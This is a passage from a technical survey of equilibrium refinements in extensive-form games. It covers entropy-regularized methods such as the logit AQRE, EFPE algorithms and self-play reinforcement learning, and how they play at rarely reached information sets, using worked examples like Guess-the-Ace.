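The endgame is a simplified version of a final betting round from the 2017 match in which the program Libratus beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. For player 2, the solver found a one-sided QPE and a QPE, but no EFPE.

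A one-sided QPE is always a Nash equilibrium but need not be a sequential equilibrium. If the machine's own strategy avoids an information set, nothing determines its behaviour there. In Safe-or-risky, for example, a machine that takes the 0 immediately may still plan to choose −1,000 at the later information set, which it never reaches.

Farina and Sandholm also warn against using one-sided QPE outside zero-sum games. Suppose the machine can choose a, which gives it 0 and the opponent 2, or b, after which the opponent chooses whether both players get −1 or 1. If the opponent threatens to choose −1, the machine prefers a. Since the machine never plays b, not even by mistake, the threat doesn't lower the opponent's payoff, so it is part of a one-sided QPE. If the machine had to play b with some positive probability, the opponent would prefer 1.

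### How hard refinements are to compute

In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every refinement discussed so far. The running time is polynomial in the size of the full game tree, so this doesn't make it practical to solve limit Texas hold'em this way. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists eight refinements with such algorithms and gives one for a ninth.

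Extensive-form proper equilibrium, a new refinement, makes mistakes less likely the more payoff they lose. At each information set, a worse action may have at most ε times the probability of a better one. Ganzfried's algorithm enforces this by changing the region of allowed action probabilities. With three actions, the region's corners are all the ways of assigning probabilities in the proportions 1 : ε : ε² to the actions. A player who maximizes expected payoff over this region gives the largest probability to the best action and the smallest to the worst. An exact linear program then finds the limit as ε goes to zero. The resulting beliefs depend on how much payoff each mistake loses the player who makes it, whereas a uniform minimum probability treats all mistakes alike.

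If the two players' interests are not strictly opposed, the linear program becomes a linear complementarity problem. Besides linear conditions, it requires that each action either be a best reply or have only its minimum probability. This requirement involves products of unknowns, which cancel out in zero-sum games. Farina and Gatti prove that finding an EFPE in such games is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists at the end of a path that an algorithm can follow step by step, but the path may be exponentially long. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is already PPAD-complete, so the refinement makes the problem no harder by this measure.

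With three or more players, exact computation is harder because a game with whole-number payoffs may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, studies two kinds of approximation. The first is a profile that almost satisfies the equilibrium conditions, in the sense that no player can gain much by deviating. Finding one is PPAD-complete for suitably relaxed versions of EFPE and QPE. The second is a profile whose probabilities are all within a given distance of those in an actual equilibrium. Finding one is FIXP_a-complete for EFPE, QPE and sequential equilibrium (including its beliefs). Problems in FIXP_a amount to approximating a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

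The second problem appears to be much harder. In a three-player game, a profile from which no player can gain more than a small ε by deviating may be far from any Nash equilibrium, unless ε is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. Each problem is equivalent, up to polynomial-time conversion, to the corresponding approximation problem for Nash equilibrium in games with one simultaneous move.

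Checking a proposed answer, however, can be harder for a refinement than for a Nash equilibrium. Verifying a Nash equilibrium only requires computing each player's best reply. Etessami cites an earlier proof, by Kristoffer Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, that deciding whether a given profile of a three-player simultaneous-move game is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard, so no efficient test exists unless P = NP.

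## Adding entropy, and the order in which the noise is removed

A floor on action probabilities forces players to use every action, and a uniform floor makes minor and severe mistakes equally likely. An entropy bonus instead gives players a small reward for randomizing, so bad actions become rare but never impossible. Many methods for large games use this bonus because it makes the equilibrium unique and easier to approach. Whether it also leads to sensible play at unreached information sets depends on how much weight the bonus has there relative to the payoffs.

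### Choosing with noise

The usual bonus is entropy, a measure of randomness. For a distribution p over n actions it is

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) · log p(a)

Entropy is zero when the player picks one action for certain, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all actions are equally likely. If action a is worth u(a), a player who maximizes Σ_a p(a) · u(a) + (1/λ) · H(p) chooses

p(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · u(b))

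This is the logit rule, and λ is its precision. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the player approaches a best reply. If three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at λ = 2, and 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at λ = 10.

The logit choice maximizes expected payoff plus the entropy bonus, so its total is at least the payoff from always playing the best action. The bonus is at most (log n)/λ, so the expected payoff falls short of the best by no more than that.

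Econometricians derive the same formula from quantal-choice models, in which a person perceives the value of each option with a random error and picks the one that looks best. A standard assumption about the errors yields the logit rule. A quantal response equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player responds in this noisy way to the others' noisy strategies.

### Noise that depends on value given arrival

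McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, carried this idea over to game trees. They treated each information set as if a separate agent moved there and called the result an agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE). In its logit form, the profile σ satisfies, at every information set I,

σ(a | I) = exp(λ · U(a | I)) / Σ_b exp(λ · U(b | I))

Here U(a | I) is the expected payoff of action a when play has reached I, beliefs at I come from Bayes' rule, and everyone follows σ afterwards. Logit probabilities are never zero, so every AQRE is fully mixed.

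In Guess-the-Ace, let x be the probability that player 1 makes the offer and q the probability that player 2 answers "not the ace". With payoffs in thousands of dollars, an offer costs player 1 an expected L(q) = (1 + 50q)/52. The AQRE solves

x = 1 / (1 + exp(λ · L(q)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · 50/52))

Player 2's equation does not contain x, so the rarity of the offer does not affect player 2's strategy. At λ = 10, player 2 guesses right with probability 0.99993, although player 1 makes the offer only about once in 18,000 games.

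As the noise vanishes, AQREs lead to sequential equilibria. At a player's last move, the logit rule gives up at most (log n)/λ of the payoff available given arrival, where n is the largest number of actions at any information set. One move earlier, the player can gain at most (log n)/λ by changing the action there and at most the same again by improving the later move. If the player can make at most k moves from I onwards, the conditional regret satisfies

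ρ_I ≤ k · (log n) / λ

This bound contains no reach probability, so as λ grows, conditional regret vanishes at every information set along a sequence of fully mixed profiles. By the limit-point argument, every limit of strategies and beliefs is then a sequential equilibrium. Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, states the theorem for any convergent sequence of AQREs. The theorem holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests are opposed.

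The logit rule also determines which beliefs remain as the noise is removed. In the game with Out, L and R, suppose player 1 gets 2 from Out, 1 from L and 0 from R, whatever player 2 does. L is then exp(λ) times as likely as R, so at λ = 10 player 2 assigns probability 0.99995 to L and picks l. Swapping the payoffs of L and R makes player 2 pick r. A uniform floor makes L and R equally likely in both cases. McKelvey and Palfrey found that in generic games the logit AQRE selects a unique sequential equilibrium.

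That selection depends on how the tree presents the choices. Under the logit rule, a player who chooses among three equally good options, A, B and C, in a single step takes each with probability 1/3. If the player first chooses between A and "not A", and then between B and C, A gets probability 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each. Many theorists hold that such an inessential change to the tree should make no difference. McKelvey and Palfrey treated the difference as a prediction about how people behave, and it matched some findings from experiments by Andrew Schotter and colleagues on games that differ only in this way. The logit AQRE also predicted patterns in two sets of signaling experiments, even where standard refinements such as the "intuitive criterion" predicted something else. In the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let a pot grow, it accounted for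 behavior that researchers had earlier attributed to altruism.

The dependence on the tree is a nuisance for a computer program, because two programmers who draw different trees for the same situation may get different sequential equilibria.

### Following the equilibrium as the noise falls

An AQRE at high λ is hard to find directly, but at λ = 0 the answer is known, because every action is equally likely. A program can start there and follow the solution as λ rises. In logarithms, the equilibrium conditions are

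log σ(a | I) − log σ(b | I) = λ · [U(a | I) − U(b | I)]

for every pair of actions at every information set, together with the condition that the probabilities at each set add up to 1. Since λ is also free to vary, there is one more unknown than there are independent equations, and the solutions form a curve.

Gambit, whose linear-programming solver returned the foolish guess in Guess-the-Ace, also includes a program that traces this curve by Turocy's method. The program alternates between a predictor step, which moves a short way along the curve's tangent, and a corrector step, which uses Newton's method to get back onto the curve. It measures its steps along the curve rather than in λ because the curve can double back, with λ falling for a while before it rises again. According to Gambit's documentation, the program stops when the largest regret is a small enough fraction of the difference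 between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

Turocy's contribution was to solve for the logarithms of the probabilities. In Guess-the-Ace at λ = 1,000, player 2 says "ace" with a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹⁸, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Its logarithm is about −962, which a computer can store easily. Beliefs at unreached information sets are ratios of such tiny probabilities, which the program can compute by subtracting logarithms.

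Turocy describes the method as practical and its results as good approximations. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, warn that it may not easily reach a desired accuracy. They follow a different curve, on which each player solves a strictly convex problem with an entropy term at every information set. Their characterization has two parameters, ε and γ. They let ε go to zero for each fixed γ, then let γ go to zero, and the limit points are sequential equilibria.

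Following a curve requires solving for all the strategies at once, which limits these methods to fairly small games.

### Noise weighted by reach

Methods for larger games usually add entropy to the sequence form, in which a player's strategy is a list of realization weights. Player i maximizes the expected payoff of the whole game plus

(1/λ) · Σ_I xᵢ(σ_I) · H(σ(· | I))

where the sum runs over the player's information sets and xᵢ(σ_I) is the weight of the player's own sequence leading to I. This is dilated entropy. The payoff is linear in each player's weights and the entropy term is strictly concave, so in a two-player zero-sum game the equilibrium is unique. A program can also compute each update in one pass through the tree.

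The expected payoff of the whole game counts what happens at I with weight xᵢ(σ_I) · r₋ᵢ(I), where r₋ᵢ(I) is the probability that chance and the other players lead to I. The entropy at I has only the weight xᵢ(σ_I). The player's own weight cancels, and at a player's last move what remains is to maximize

r₋ᵢ(I) · Σ_a σ(a | I) · U(a | I) + (1/λ) · H(σ(· | I))

The solution is the logit rule with precision λ · r₋ᵢ(I) instead of λ. At earlier moves, the formula also includes the entropy of the player's later choices.

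In Guess-the-Ace, player 1's equation stays as before, but player 2's becomes

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · x · 50/52))

At λ = 10 the solution is x = 0.0058 and q = 0.514. Player 2 chooses as a player with precision 0.058 would, and earns about $514 per offer instead of $981. Raising the precision makes matters worse:

| λ | Right guess, AQRE | Right guess, reach-weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.723 | 0.585 |
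| 5 | 0.992 | 0.567 |
| 10 | 0.99993 | 0.514 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 | 0.5002 |

Whenever q is at least 1/2, making an offer lowers player 1's expected payoff by at least 0.5, so x is below exp(−λ/2). Player 2's effective precision, λ · x, therefore goes to zero as λ grows, and q goes to 1/2. The limit is a Nash equilibrium with zero exploitability, but in it player 2 chooses between two actions with equal probability even though $1,000 is at stake.

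The same thing happens wherever a player's last move is reached only after an opponent's mistake. If the mistake lowers the opponent's payoff by c, its probability shrinks roughly like exp(−λ · c), much faster than λ grows, so the player's choice drifts towards uniform play. This problem does not arise at information sets that only the player's own strategy avoids. In Safe-or-risky nobody else moves, so r₋ᵢ is 1 at the second choice and the player learns to take 0 over −1,000.

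*Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) uses the sequence form to compute the quantal response equilibrium of the normal form, in which each player picks one plan for the whole game. The method follows this equilibrium as λ grows, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium. In Guess-the-Ace each plan consists of a single action, so the right-hand column of the table gives the normal-form solution.

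### Combining entropy with a floor

Reach-weighted entropy fails because nothing keeps the others' mistakes from vanishing. Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2024), in *Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, therefore combined it with a floor. In their game G(λ, ε), player 1 maximizes and player 2 minimizes

x·U·y − (1/λ) · d₁(x) + (1/λ) · d₂(y)

Here x and y are the players' sequence weights and x·U·y is player 1's expected payoff. The functions d₁ and d₂ add up, over each player's information sets, the player's own weight for the set times a constant α_I times

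Σ_a (σ(a | I) − ε) · log(σ(a | I) − ε)

With ε = 0 this is the negative of the entropy. With ε > 0, its slope becomes infinite as any action's probability falls to ε, so every action keeps a probability above ε without any separate constraint. For given action values, the player applies the logit rule and then blends the result with the floor:

σ(a | I) = ε + (1 − nε) · (logit probability of a)

where n is the number of actions at I. This is the same map that takes the choices of regret matching into the allowed region in the version of CFR with a floor.

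For every λ and ε the game has exactly one equilibrium. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game Γ(ε), which has the floor but no entropy. The approximation error is proportional to 1/λ. If λ goes to infinity first and then ε goes to zero, the limit is an EFPE.

A learning program cannot take two limits in turn, because the first would never finish. It has to change λ and ε together, and their relative speed then decides the outcome. With α_I = 1, the equations for Guess-the-Ace become

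x = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(λ · L(q)))

q = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−λ · x · 50/52))

For large λ, x is almost exactly ε, so player 2's effective precision is about λ · ε. The table gives the probability of the right guess for three relationships between λ and ε.

| Floor ε | λ = 1/√ε | λ = 1/ε | λ = 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.535 | 0.719 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.508 | 0.723 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.502 | 0.723 | 0.9999 |
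| Limit | 0.5 | 0.723 | 1 |

The noise, the trembles and exploitability all go to zero in each of the three sequences, but player 2 guesses sensibly in the limit only in the last column.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove the general point with a game in which both players move once, at the same time. The table shows player 1's payoff, which equals player 2's loss.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
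| Top | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bottom | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Bottom is always worse for player 1 than Middle, so in equilibrium player 1 plays Top with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3. Player 2 plays Center with probability 2/3. Left and Right then give player 2 the same expected loss, so any split of the remaining 1/3 between them gives an equilibrium. But if player 1 plays Bottom by mistake, player 2 loses 0.6 with Left and only 0.2 with Right. In the only EFPE, player 2 therefore never plays Left.

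If the floor goes to zero first and the entropy afterwards, player 2 plays Left and Right with probability 1/6 each in the limit. Let b be the probability of Bottom. The odds of Left against Right are exp(−λ · 0.4b). Without a floor, b shrinks roughly like exp(−λ/6), and at λ = 60 the odds are within about 0.04% of even. With a floor, b is at least ε, so the odds are at most exp(−0.4 · λ · ε), and the probability of Left goes to zero if λ · ε grows without limit.

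In this game, play reaches both players' information sets with probability 1, so the two kinds of entropy coincide. The limit with even odds is therefore also the limit of AQREs. It is a sequential equilibrium, as the theorem implies, but it uses a weakly dominated action.

### How fast the entropy must vanish

In their main theorem, Bernasconi and colleagues prove that there is a function m(ε) such that, as λ goes to infinity and ε to zero, the equilibria of G(λ, ε) converge to an EFPE if 1/λ stays below m(ε). This holds because, for each fixed ε, the equilibrium of G(λ, ε) converges to a limit as λ grows. The proof doesn't determine how large λ must be for a given ε, so it doesn't provide a schedule for changing the two together. The 2022 preprint, *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria*, had stated a more concrete condition, 1/λ < ε^d for a sufficiently large whole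 number d, which the published version replaced with the unspecified function m(ε).

No single power of ε can be used for λ in all games. In Guess-the-Ace the opponent has to make one mistake, so λ must grow faster than 1/ε. If an opponent must make three costly mistakes in a row before a player's last move, r₋ᵢ(I) is close to ε³, and λ must grow faster than 1/ε³. With λ = 1/ε², the effective precision at that move would be about ε, and the player's choice would become close to uniformly random as the floor went to zero.

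Bernasconi and colleagues argue that, without entropy, a learning program cannot follow the equilibria of Γ(ε) as ε shrinks. These equilibria need not be unique, and as ε changes they may jump or split into several branches. A procedure that relies on its latest strategies converging needs a single target that moves smoothly, and entropy provides one.

### The algorithm

The algorithm works in phases. In phase k, it fixes λ_k and ε_k and takes β^k steps towards the equilibrium of the resulting game, where β is slightly above 1. The next phase starts from the final strategies of phase k.

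Each step is a form of optimistic mirror descent. Mirror descent moves a strategy towards actions that currently pay well, while a penalty for distance from the previous strategy keeps the move short. The program keeps a base strategy and a played strategy for each player and updates them as follows:

1. It computes what each action earns against the opponent's played strategy.
2. It moves the base strategy to the best trade-off between these payoffs, the entropy term and the distance from the old base.
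3. It moves again from the new base, using the same payoffs, and plays the result in the next step.

The last move is optimistic because it assumes that the next payoffs will resemble the current ones. Ordinary mirror descent would use a linear approximation of the entropy term, but the term's slope is infinite at the floor, so the program keeps the term exact. It can still compute each move in one pass from the end of the tree to the start, using a logit formula at every information set.

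Within a phase, the distance to the equilibrium after t steps is at most a constant times (λ/(λ + η))^(t/2), where η is the learning rate. Halving this bound takes about 1.4 · λ/η steps. With η = 1, that is about 14,000 steps at λ = 10⁴ and 1.4 million at λ = 10⁶, the value that λ = 1/ε³ requires when ε = 0.01. Requiring the entropy to vanish quickly therefore slows every phase.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the latest strategies converge to an exact EFPE, provided that λ_k² also stays below a bound proportional to β^k. In the original game, the Nash gap (the total the two players could gain by each deviating alone) falls as 1/√T over T steps. They do not prove a rate for the distance to an EFPE. Even for simultaneous games, the corresponding rate for limits of quantal response equilibria is an open problem.

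### Tests on small games

The tests covered five games and ran for ten million steps. Kuhn poker is a three-card game with one round of betting. In Goofspiel, players bid cards for prizes. Bernasconi and colleagues designed another game, deep rock-paper-scissors, for the tests. In equilibrium, player 1 ends this game with the first move, so play never reaches the later information sets.

They compared the algorithm with plain CFR and with the excessive gap technique, each without a floor and with floors of 0.01 and 0.001. They measured the Nash gap and the average conditional regret over all information sets.

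| Game | Information sets | Lowest average conditional regret | Lowest Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 6 | new algorithm | new algorithm |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 114 | new algorithm | new algorithm |
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 390 | new algorithm | new algorithm, by a factor of about 100 |
| Goofspiel | 57 | new algorithm | another method |
| Deep rock-paper-scissors | 3 | new algorithm | CFR, by a factor of about 100 |

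Bernasconi and colleagues say the advantage in conditional regret is orders of magnitude. In the three-by-three game, the latest strategies also came more than ten times closer to the game's only EFPE than those of the next best methods, CFR and the excessive gap technique without a floor. Among the versions with a floor, the one with the smaller floor came closer.

Three details make the comparison less decisive. It used CFR's average strategy, which can keep early mistakes, as in Safe-or-risky. It left out the fastest variants, such as Predictive CFR+. It also averaged regret over 390 information sets, which can hide a large regret at a few of them, whereas the earlier Leduc experiments with floors reported the largest regret at any information set.

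Bernasconi and colleagues give the schedule λ_k = 1/ε_k², but nobody has shown that it meets the condition of their theorem. The condition may well fail at the rarest information sets in Leduc, because the game allows several betting mistakes in a row. The article also gives ε_k = (1 − 10⁻⁴)^k, which starts with a floor of 0.9999. Two actions cannot both have that probability, so the runs must have scaled the floor in a way the article doesn't describe. The experiments show that shrinking a floor and an entropy term together works well on small games, but they do not test the theorem's limit.

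### Where other regularized methods end up

Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, keeps λ fixed and approaches the regularized equilibrium directly. Besides the penalty for moving far from the last strategy, each update has a second penalty for distance from a fixed reference strategy, the "magnet". If the magnet is uniform play and an action currently earns v(a), the update is

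σ_new(a) ∝ [σ_old(a) · exp(η · v(a))]^(λ/(λ + η))

where ∝ means "proportional to". A strategy that the update leaves unchanged has σ(a) ∝ exp(λ · v(a)), the logit rule. The choice of v therefore decides which equilibrium comes out.

Sokota and colleagues proved that the latest strategies converge at a geometric rate with the sequence form and dilated entropy. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) likewise lists the method among those that rely on counterfactual values. Its proved limit is therefore the reach-weighted equilibrium. In Guess-the-Ace at λ = 10, the method converges quickly to strategies in which player 2 guesses right 51% of the time, and raising λ afterwards brings this closer to 50%. If v is instead the value given arrival, the strategies that the update leaves unchanged are exactly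 the logit AQREs. But the convergence proof does not cover this variant, because it depends on payoffs that are linear in each player's sequence weights.

Regularized Nash dynamics, by Julien Perolat and colleagues, never removes the noise at all. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* starts from a learning rule under which players favor actions with high accumulated payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, this rule can circle the equilibrium forever and keep returning close to where it started. Changing the rewards makes it converge. Each time a player takes action a at I, the player loses

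η · log(σ(a | I) / m(a | I))

and the opponent gains the same amount. Here m is a reference strategy and η now sets the strength of the penalty. Once play has settled, the program replaces m by the strategies it has reached and starts again. The penalty vanishes when σ equals m, so the process can converge to an exact Nash equilibrium while η stays fixed.

Players pay this penalty only when play actually arrives at I. Payoffs and penalties therefore carry the same weight, the probability of reaching I, and the weight cancels. The settled strategies satisfy

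σ(a | I) ∝ m(a | I) · exp(U(a | I)/η)

where U(a | I) is the value given arrival, including later penalties. In Guess-the-Ace, each replacement multiplies the odds of the right guess by exp(50/(52η)). With η = 1 and a uniform start, ten replacements give the same 0.99993 as the AQRE at λ = 10.

The published theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, but if the settled strategies and their Bayes beliefs both converge, the limit is a sequential equilibrium. An action that stays worse than another at I loses probability relative to it by at least a fixed factor at every replacement, so its probability goes to zero. The later penalties also go to zero, so the limit uses only optimal actions. The rest of the argument is the same as the one Hendon and colleagues used for fictitious play. The theorem does not establish that the beliefs converge.

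Liu and colleagues also use a penalty whose weight includes the strategies of both players, and they add a floor. They prove that, when the floor and the strength of the penalty are fixed, at least one of the strategies produced during learning comes close to the equilibrium of this regularized game. In such an equilibrium, conditional regret at every information set is at most a constant times the floor plus a constant times the strength of the penalty. Every limit of these equilibria is therefore a sequential equilibrium, in whatever order the floor and the penalty strength go to zero. With this kind of entropy, the order matters only for reaching an EFPE, as the three-by-three game shows. The convergence proof does not cover a program that lowers the floor and the penalty strength as it learns.

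Recent work on latest strategies has mostly focused on how fast they converge. In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) study players who see only their own actions and the outcome of each round. Some of the same researchers had shown in 2025 that, if such players cannot communicate, no method can guarantee that the exploitability of their latest strategies falls faster than t^(−1/4). The new algorithm achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor, with high probability and in every round, and the result extends to extensive-form games. Averages of strategies can reach t^(−1/2). Reducing exploitability tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds with the latest strategies and 100 times as many with averages. Each update of the new algorithm has to go through the whole game tree, and Fiegel and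 colleagues leave open whether there is an update that needs less computation.

Replacing entropy with a log-barrier subtracts τ · log(1/w) from the player's payoff for each sequence weight w. With this penalty, a bad action's probability shrinks only in proportion to τ, not exponentially. In the regularized game for Guess-the-Ace, player 1 makes the offer with probability about τ/L(q). Player 2's payoff from a better guess then shrinks at the same rate as the penalty, so player 2 guesses right with probability 0.66 for every small τ. This is better than a coin toss, but it does not improve as τ goes to zero, even though exploitability vanishes.

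## Reinforcement learning from sampled self-play

In their basic forms, CFR and the regularized methods compute a value for every action at every information set in each round. This is impossible in Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces and whose tree has about 10⁵³⁵ positions. Reinforcement learning needs only sampled games. The program plays against itself and makes the actions that led to good results more likely. According to Liu and colleagues, a sampled game of Stratego passes through at most about 4,000 information sets, while a version of CFR that samples the moves of chance and the opponent, but tries all of the player's own, would have to visit more than 10²⁰⁰ in every round.

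The price of sampling is that the program learns only about positions that come up.

### Action values and counterfactual values

Reinforcement learning relies on action values. The action value Q_i(I, a) is the average payoff of player i after reaching information set I and choosing a, if everyone then follows the current strategies σ. A program can estimate it by averaging the payoffs of the games in which this happened. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, derived its relation to the counterfactual value v_i(I, a) that CFR uses. By definition,

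Q_i(I, a) = Σ_h [r(h) / Σ_h′ r(h′)] · Σ_z r(z | ha, σ) · u_i(z)

where h and h′ run over the positions in I and z over the ends of the tree. The fraction is the Bayes belief in h. The player's own contribution cancels out of it, as before, and leaves r₋ᵢ(h)/r₋ᵢ(I), the share that depends on chance and the others. Therefore

Q_i(I, a) = v_i(I, a) / r₋ᵢ(I)

If player 1 makes the offer in Guess-the-Ace once in a thousand games, the counterfactual values of the two guesses are about 2 cents and 98 cents, and their action values are $19 and $981. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the average action value under the player's own strategy. It equals the counterfactual regret divided by the probability of the offer, here one in a thousand.

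The program never has to compute the Bayes beliefs, because likelier positions appear more often in the sampled games. Action values therefore measure what a choice is worth once play has reached the point where it is made, as sequential rationality requires.

Many programs don't use these values evenly across the tree. Policy gradient methods change the parameters of a strategy in the direction that raises the player's overall payoff, which is

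Σ_I r(I) · Σ_a ∇σ(a | I) · Q_i(I, a)

Here r(I) is the probability that play reaches information set I, and ∇σ(a | I) is the gradient of the probability of action a with respect to the parameters. Each visit counts in full, but an information set's total influence is proportional to how often play reaches it. If play reaches a set once in 10,000 games, a mistake that costs $961.54 there has about the same weight as a ten-cent mistake in every game.

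### How often a position comes up

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs for mid-sized games on 2,000 batches of 2,048 games, about 4.1 million games in all. They updated the strategies after every batch and kept the last 64 batches for reuse. At that scale, the expected numbers of visits are:

| Play reaches the set | In one batch | In the last 64 batches | In the whole run |
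|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 games | 20 | 1,311 | 40,960 |
| Once in 10,000 games | 0.2 | 13 | 410 |
| Once in 1,000,000 games | 0.002 | 0.13 | 4 |

At the information set in the middle row, the program tries an action that has probability 5% only about 20 times in the whole run. If payoffs are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the standard error of the action's estimated value is about 0.22, so the program can easily misrank two actions whose values differ by 0.2.

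The estimates are also out of date, because about 81% of batches contain no visit to that set and the strategies change after each batch. In the earlier game where player 2 can take a sure 0.4 or pass, passing becomes worthless once player 1 has learned not to pay, but player 2 can learn this only from later visits, which may never happen.

A program can weight rare visits more heavily instead, but this adds noise. Suppose the player's own strategy leads towards I once in 100 games, chance and the opponent also do so once in 100, and action a then always pays 1. The counterfactual value of a is 0.01. To estimate it from sampled games, the program must divide each payoff by the player's own reach probability, which gives 100 in one game out of 10,000 and zero in the rest. The average is right, but the standard deviation is about 1, a hundred times the value, and neural networks learn badly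 from such noisy targets.

### Balancing a player's own exploration

The player's own part of the problem has a good solution. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies players who see only their own information sets, actions and rewards. It defines a balanced exploration strategy for each depth of the tree. Before that depth, the strategy chooses each action in proportion to the number of the player's information sets at that depth that follow the action. From that depth on, it chooses uniformly.

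Suppose a player reaches a twentieth decision only by choosing In 19 times in a row, because Out ends the game. Uniformly random play reaches that decision once in 524,288 games on average. The balanced strategy for that depth reaches it in every game, because Out leads to no information set at that depth and the strategy therefore always chooses In.

Bai and colleagues built this strategy into versions of CFR and mirror descent and bounded the number of games needed for an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. In the table, the first player has X information sets and A actions, and the second has Y information sets and B actions. The bounds leave out constants, logarithms and factors for the length of the game. The example has 1,000 information sets and three actions per player, with ε = 0.1.

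| Method | Games needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, early 2021 version | (X⁴A³ + Y⁴B³)/ε² | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Mirror descent, improved 2021 version | (X²A + Y²B)/ε² | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Balanced CFR or mirror descent | (XA + YB)/ε² | 6 × 10⁵ |
| Minimum for any method | (XA + YB)/ε² | 6 × 10⁵ |

So no method can do much better in the worst case. But the guarantee is only that the average strategies approximate a Nash equilibrium. For games with more than two players or without strictly opposed interests, Bai and colleagues prove convergence only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept. Balancing also doesn't help when the opponent's play keeps a position from being reached. In Guess-the-Ace, player 2 moves only after an offer, so no exploration by player 2 can bring one about.

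### Policy gradients with a guarantee

CFR's proof adds up counterfactual regrets, and action values lack the weights that make the sum work. For years, policy gradient methods therefore had no convergence guarantee in games with hidden information. Liu and colleagues supplied one for an algorithm called QFR, which repeats these steps:

1. It plays one game with the current strategies.
2. For each information set on the path, it credits the action taken with the final payoff, adjusted for the regularization penalties and divided by the probability of that action. The other actions get zero.
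3. It moves the strategy at those sets towards the better actions and keeps every action above a floor.
4. It leaves the strategy at all other information sets unchanged.

On average, the credit is the action value times the full reach probability of the set. This equals the counterfactual value times the player's own reach probability, which changes as the player learns. The proof works if this factor stays away from zero and changes slowly. The floor ensures the first condition, and Liu and colleagues meet the second by using smaller learning rates early in the tree than late in it. Then, with high probability, at least one of the first T strategies is within a distance of order 1/√T of the target.

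The result goes beyond Nash equilibrium because its target, the regularized equilibrium with a floor, has small conditional regret everywhere. However, the bound on the distance is inversely proportional to the smallest reach probability, which can be tiny even with a floor. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the T strategies is the good one. Liu and colleagues suggest finding it by computing exploitability regularly, but this test can miss bad play at rare positions.

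The paper tests QFR with 100 runs on each of four small games, using the same learning rate everywhere, which is a simpler choice than the theorem requires. In all four games, QFR had lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent and sampled versions of CFR and CFR+. In liar's dice, a method with balanced exploration had lower exploitability than QFR (0.167 versus 0.174). The paper does not report conditional regret.

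Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved that a regularized method in which the players take turns updating converges. This is difficult to prove because a player's payoff is not concave in the action probabilities, so a gradient method might get stuck at a poor strategy. Their result concerns Nash equilibrium.

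### Neural networks and their benchmarks

In large games, a neural network replaces the table of strategies, taking a description of what the player has seen and returning action probabilities. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, reached superhuman play in Stratego this way. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reached superhuman play in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, after seven days of training on four graphics processors. Their program came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Win rates measure strength against particular opponents, so they don't establish how close a program is to an equilibrium.

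Many researchers had thought that plain self-play would fail in such games, because players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They therefore built neural versions of fictitious play and CFR. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether the added complexity helps. The generic methods in their comparison included proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Like magnetic mirror descent, PPO favors actions with a positive advantage, adds an entropy bonus and limits the size of each update.

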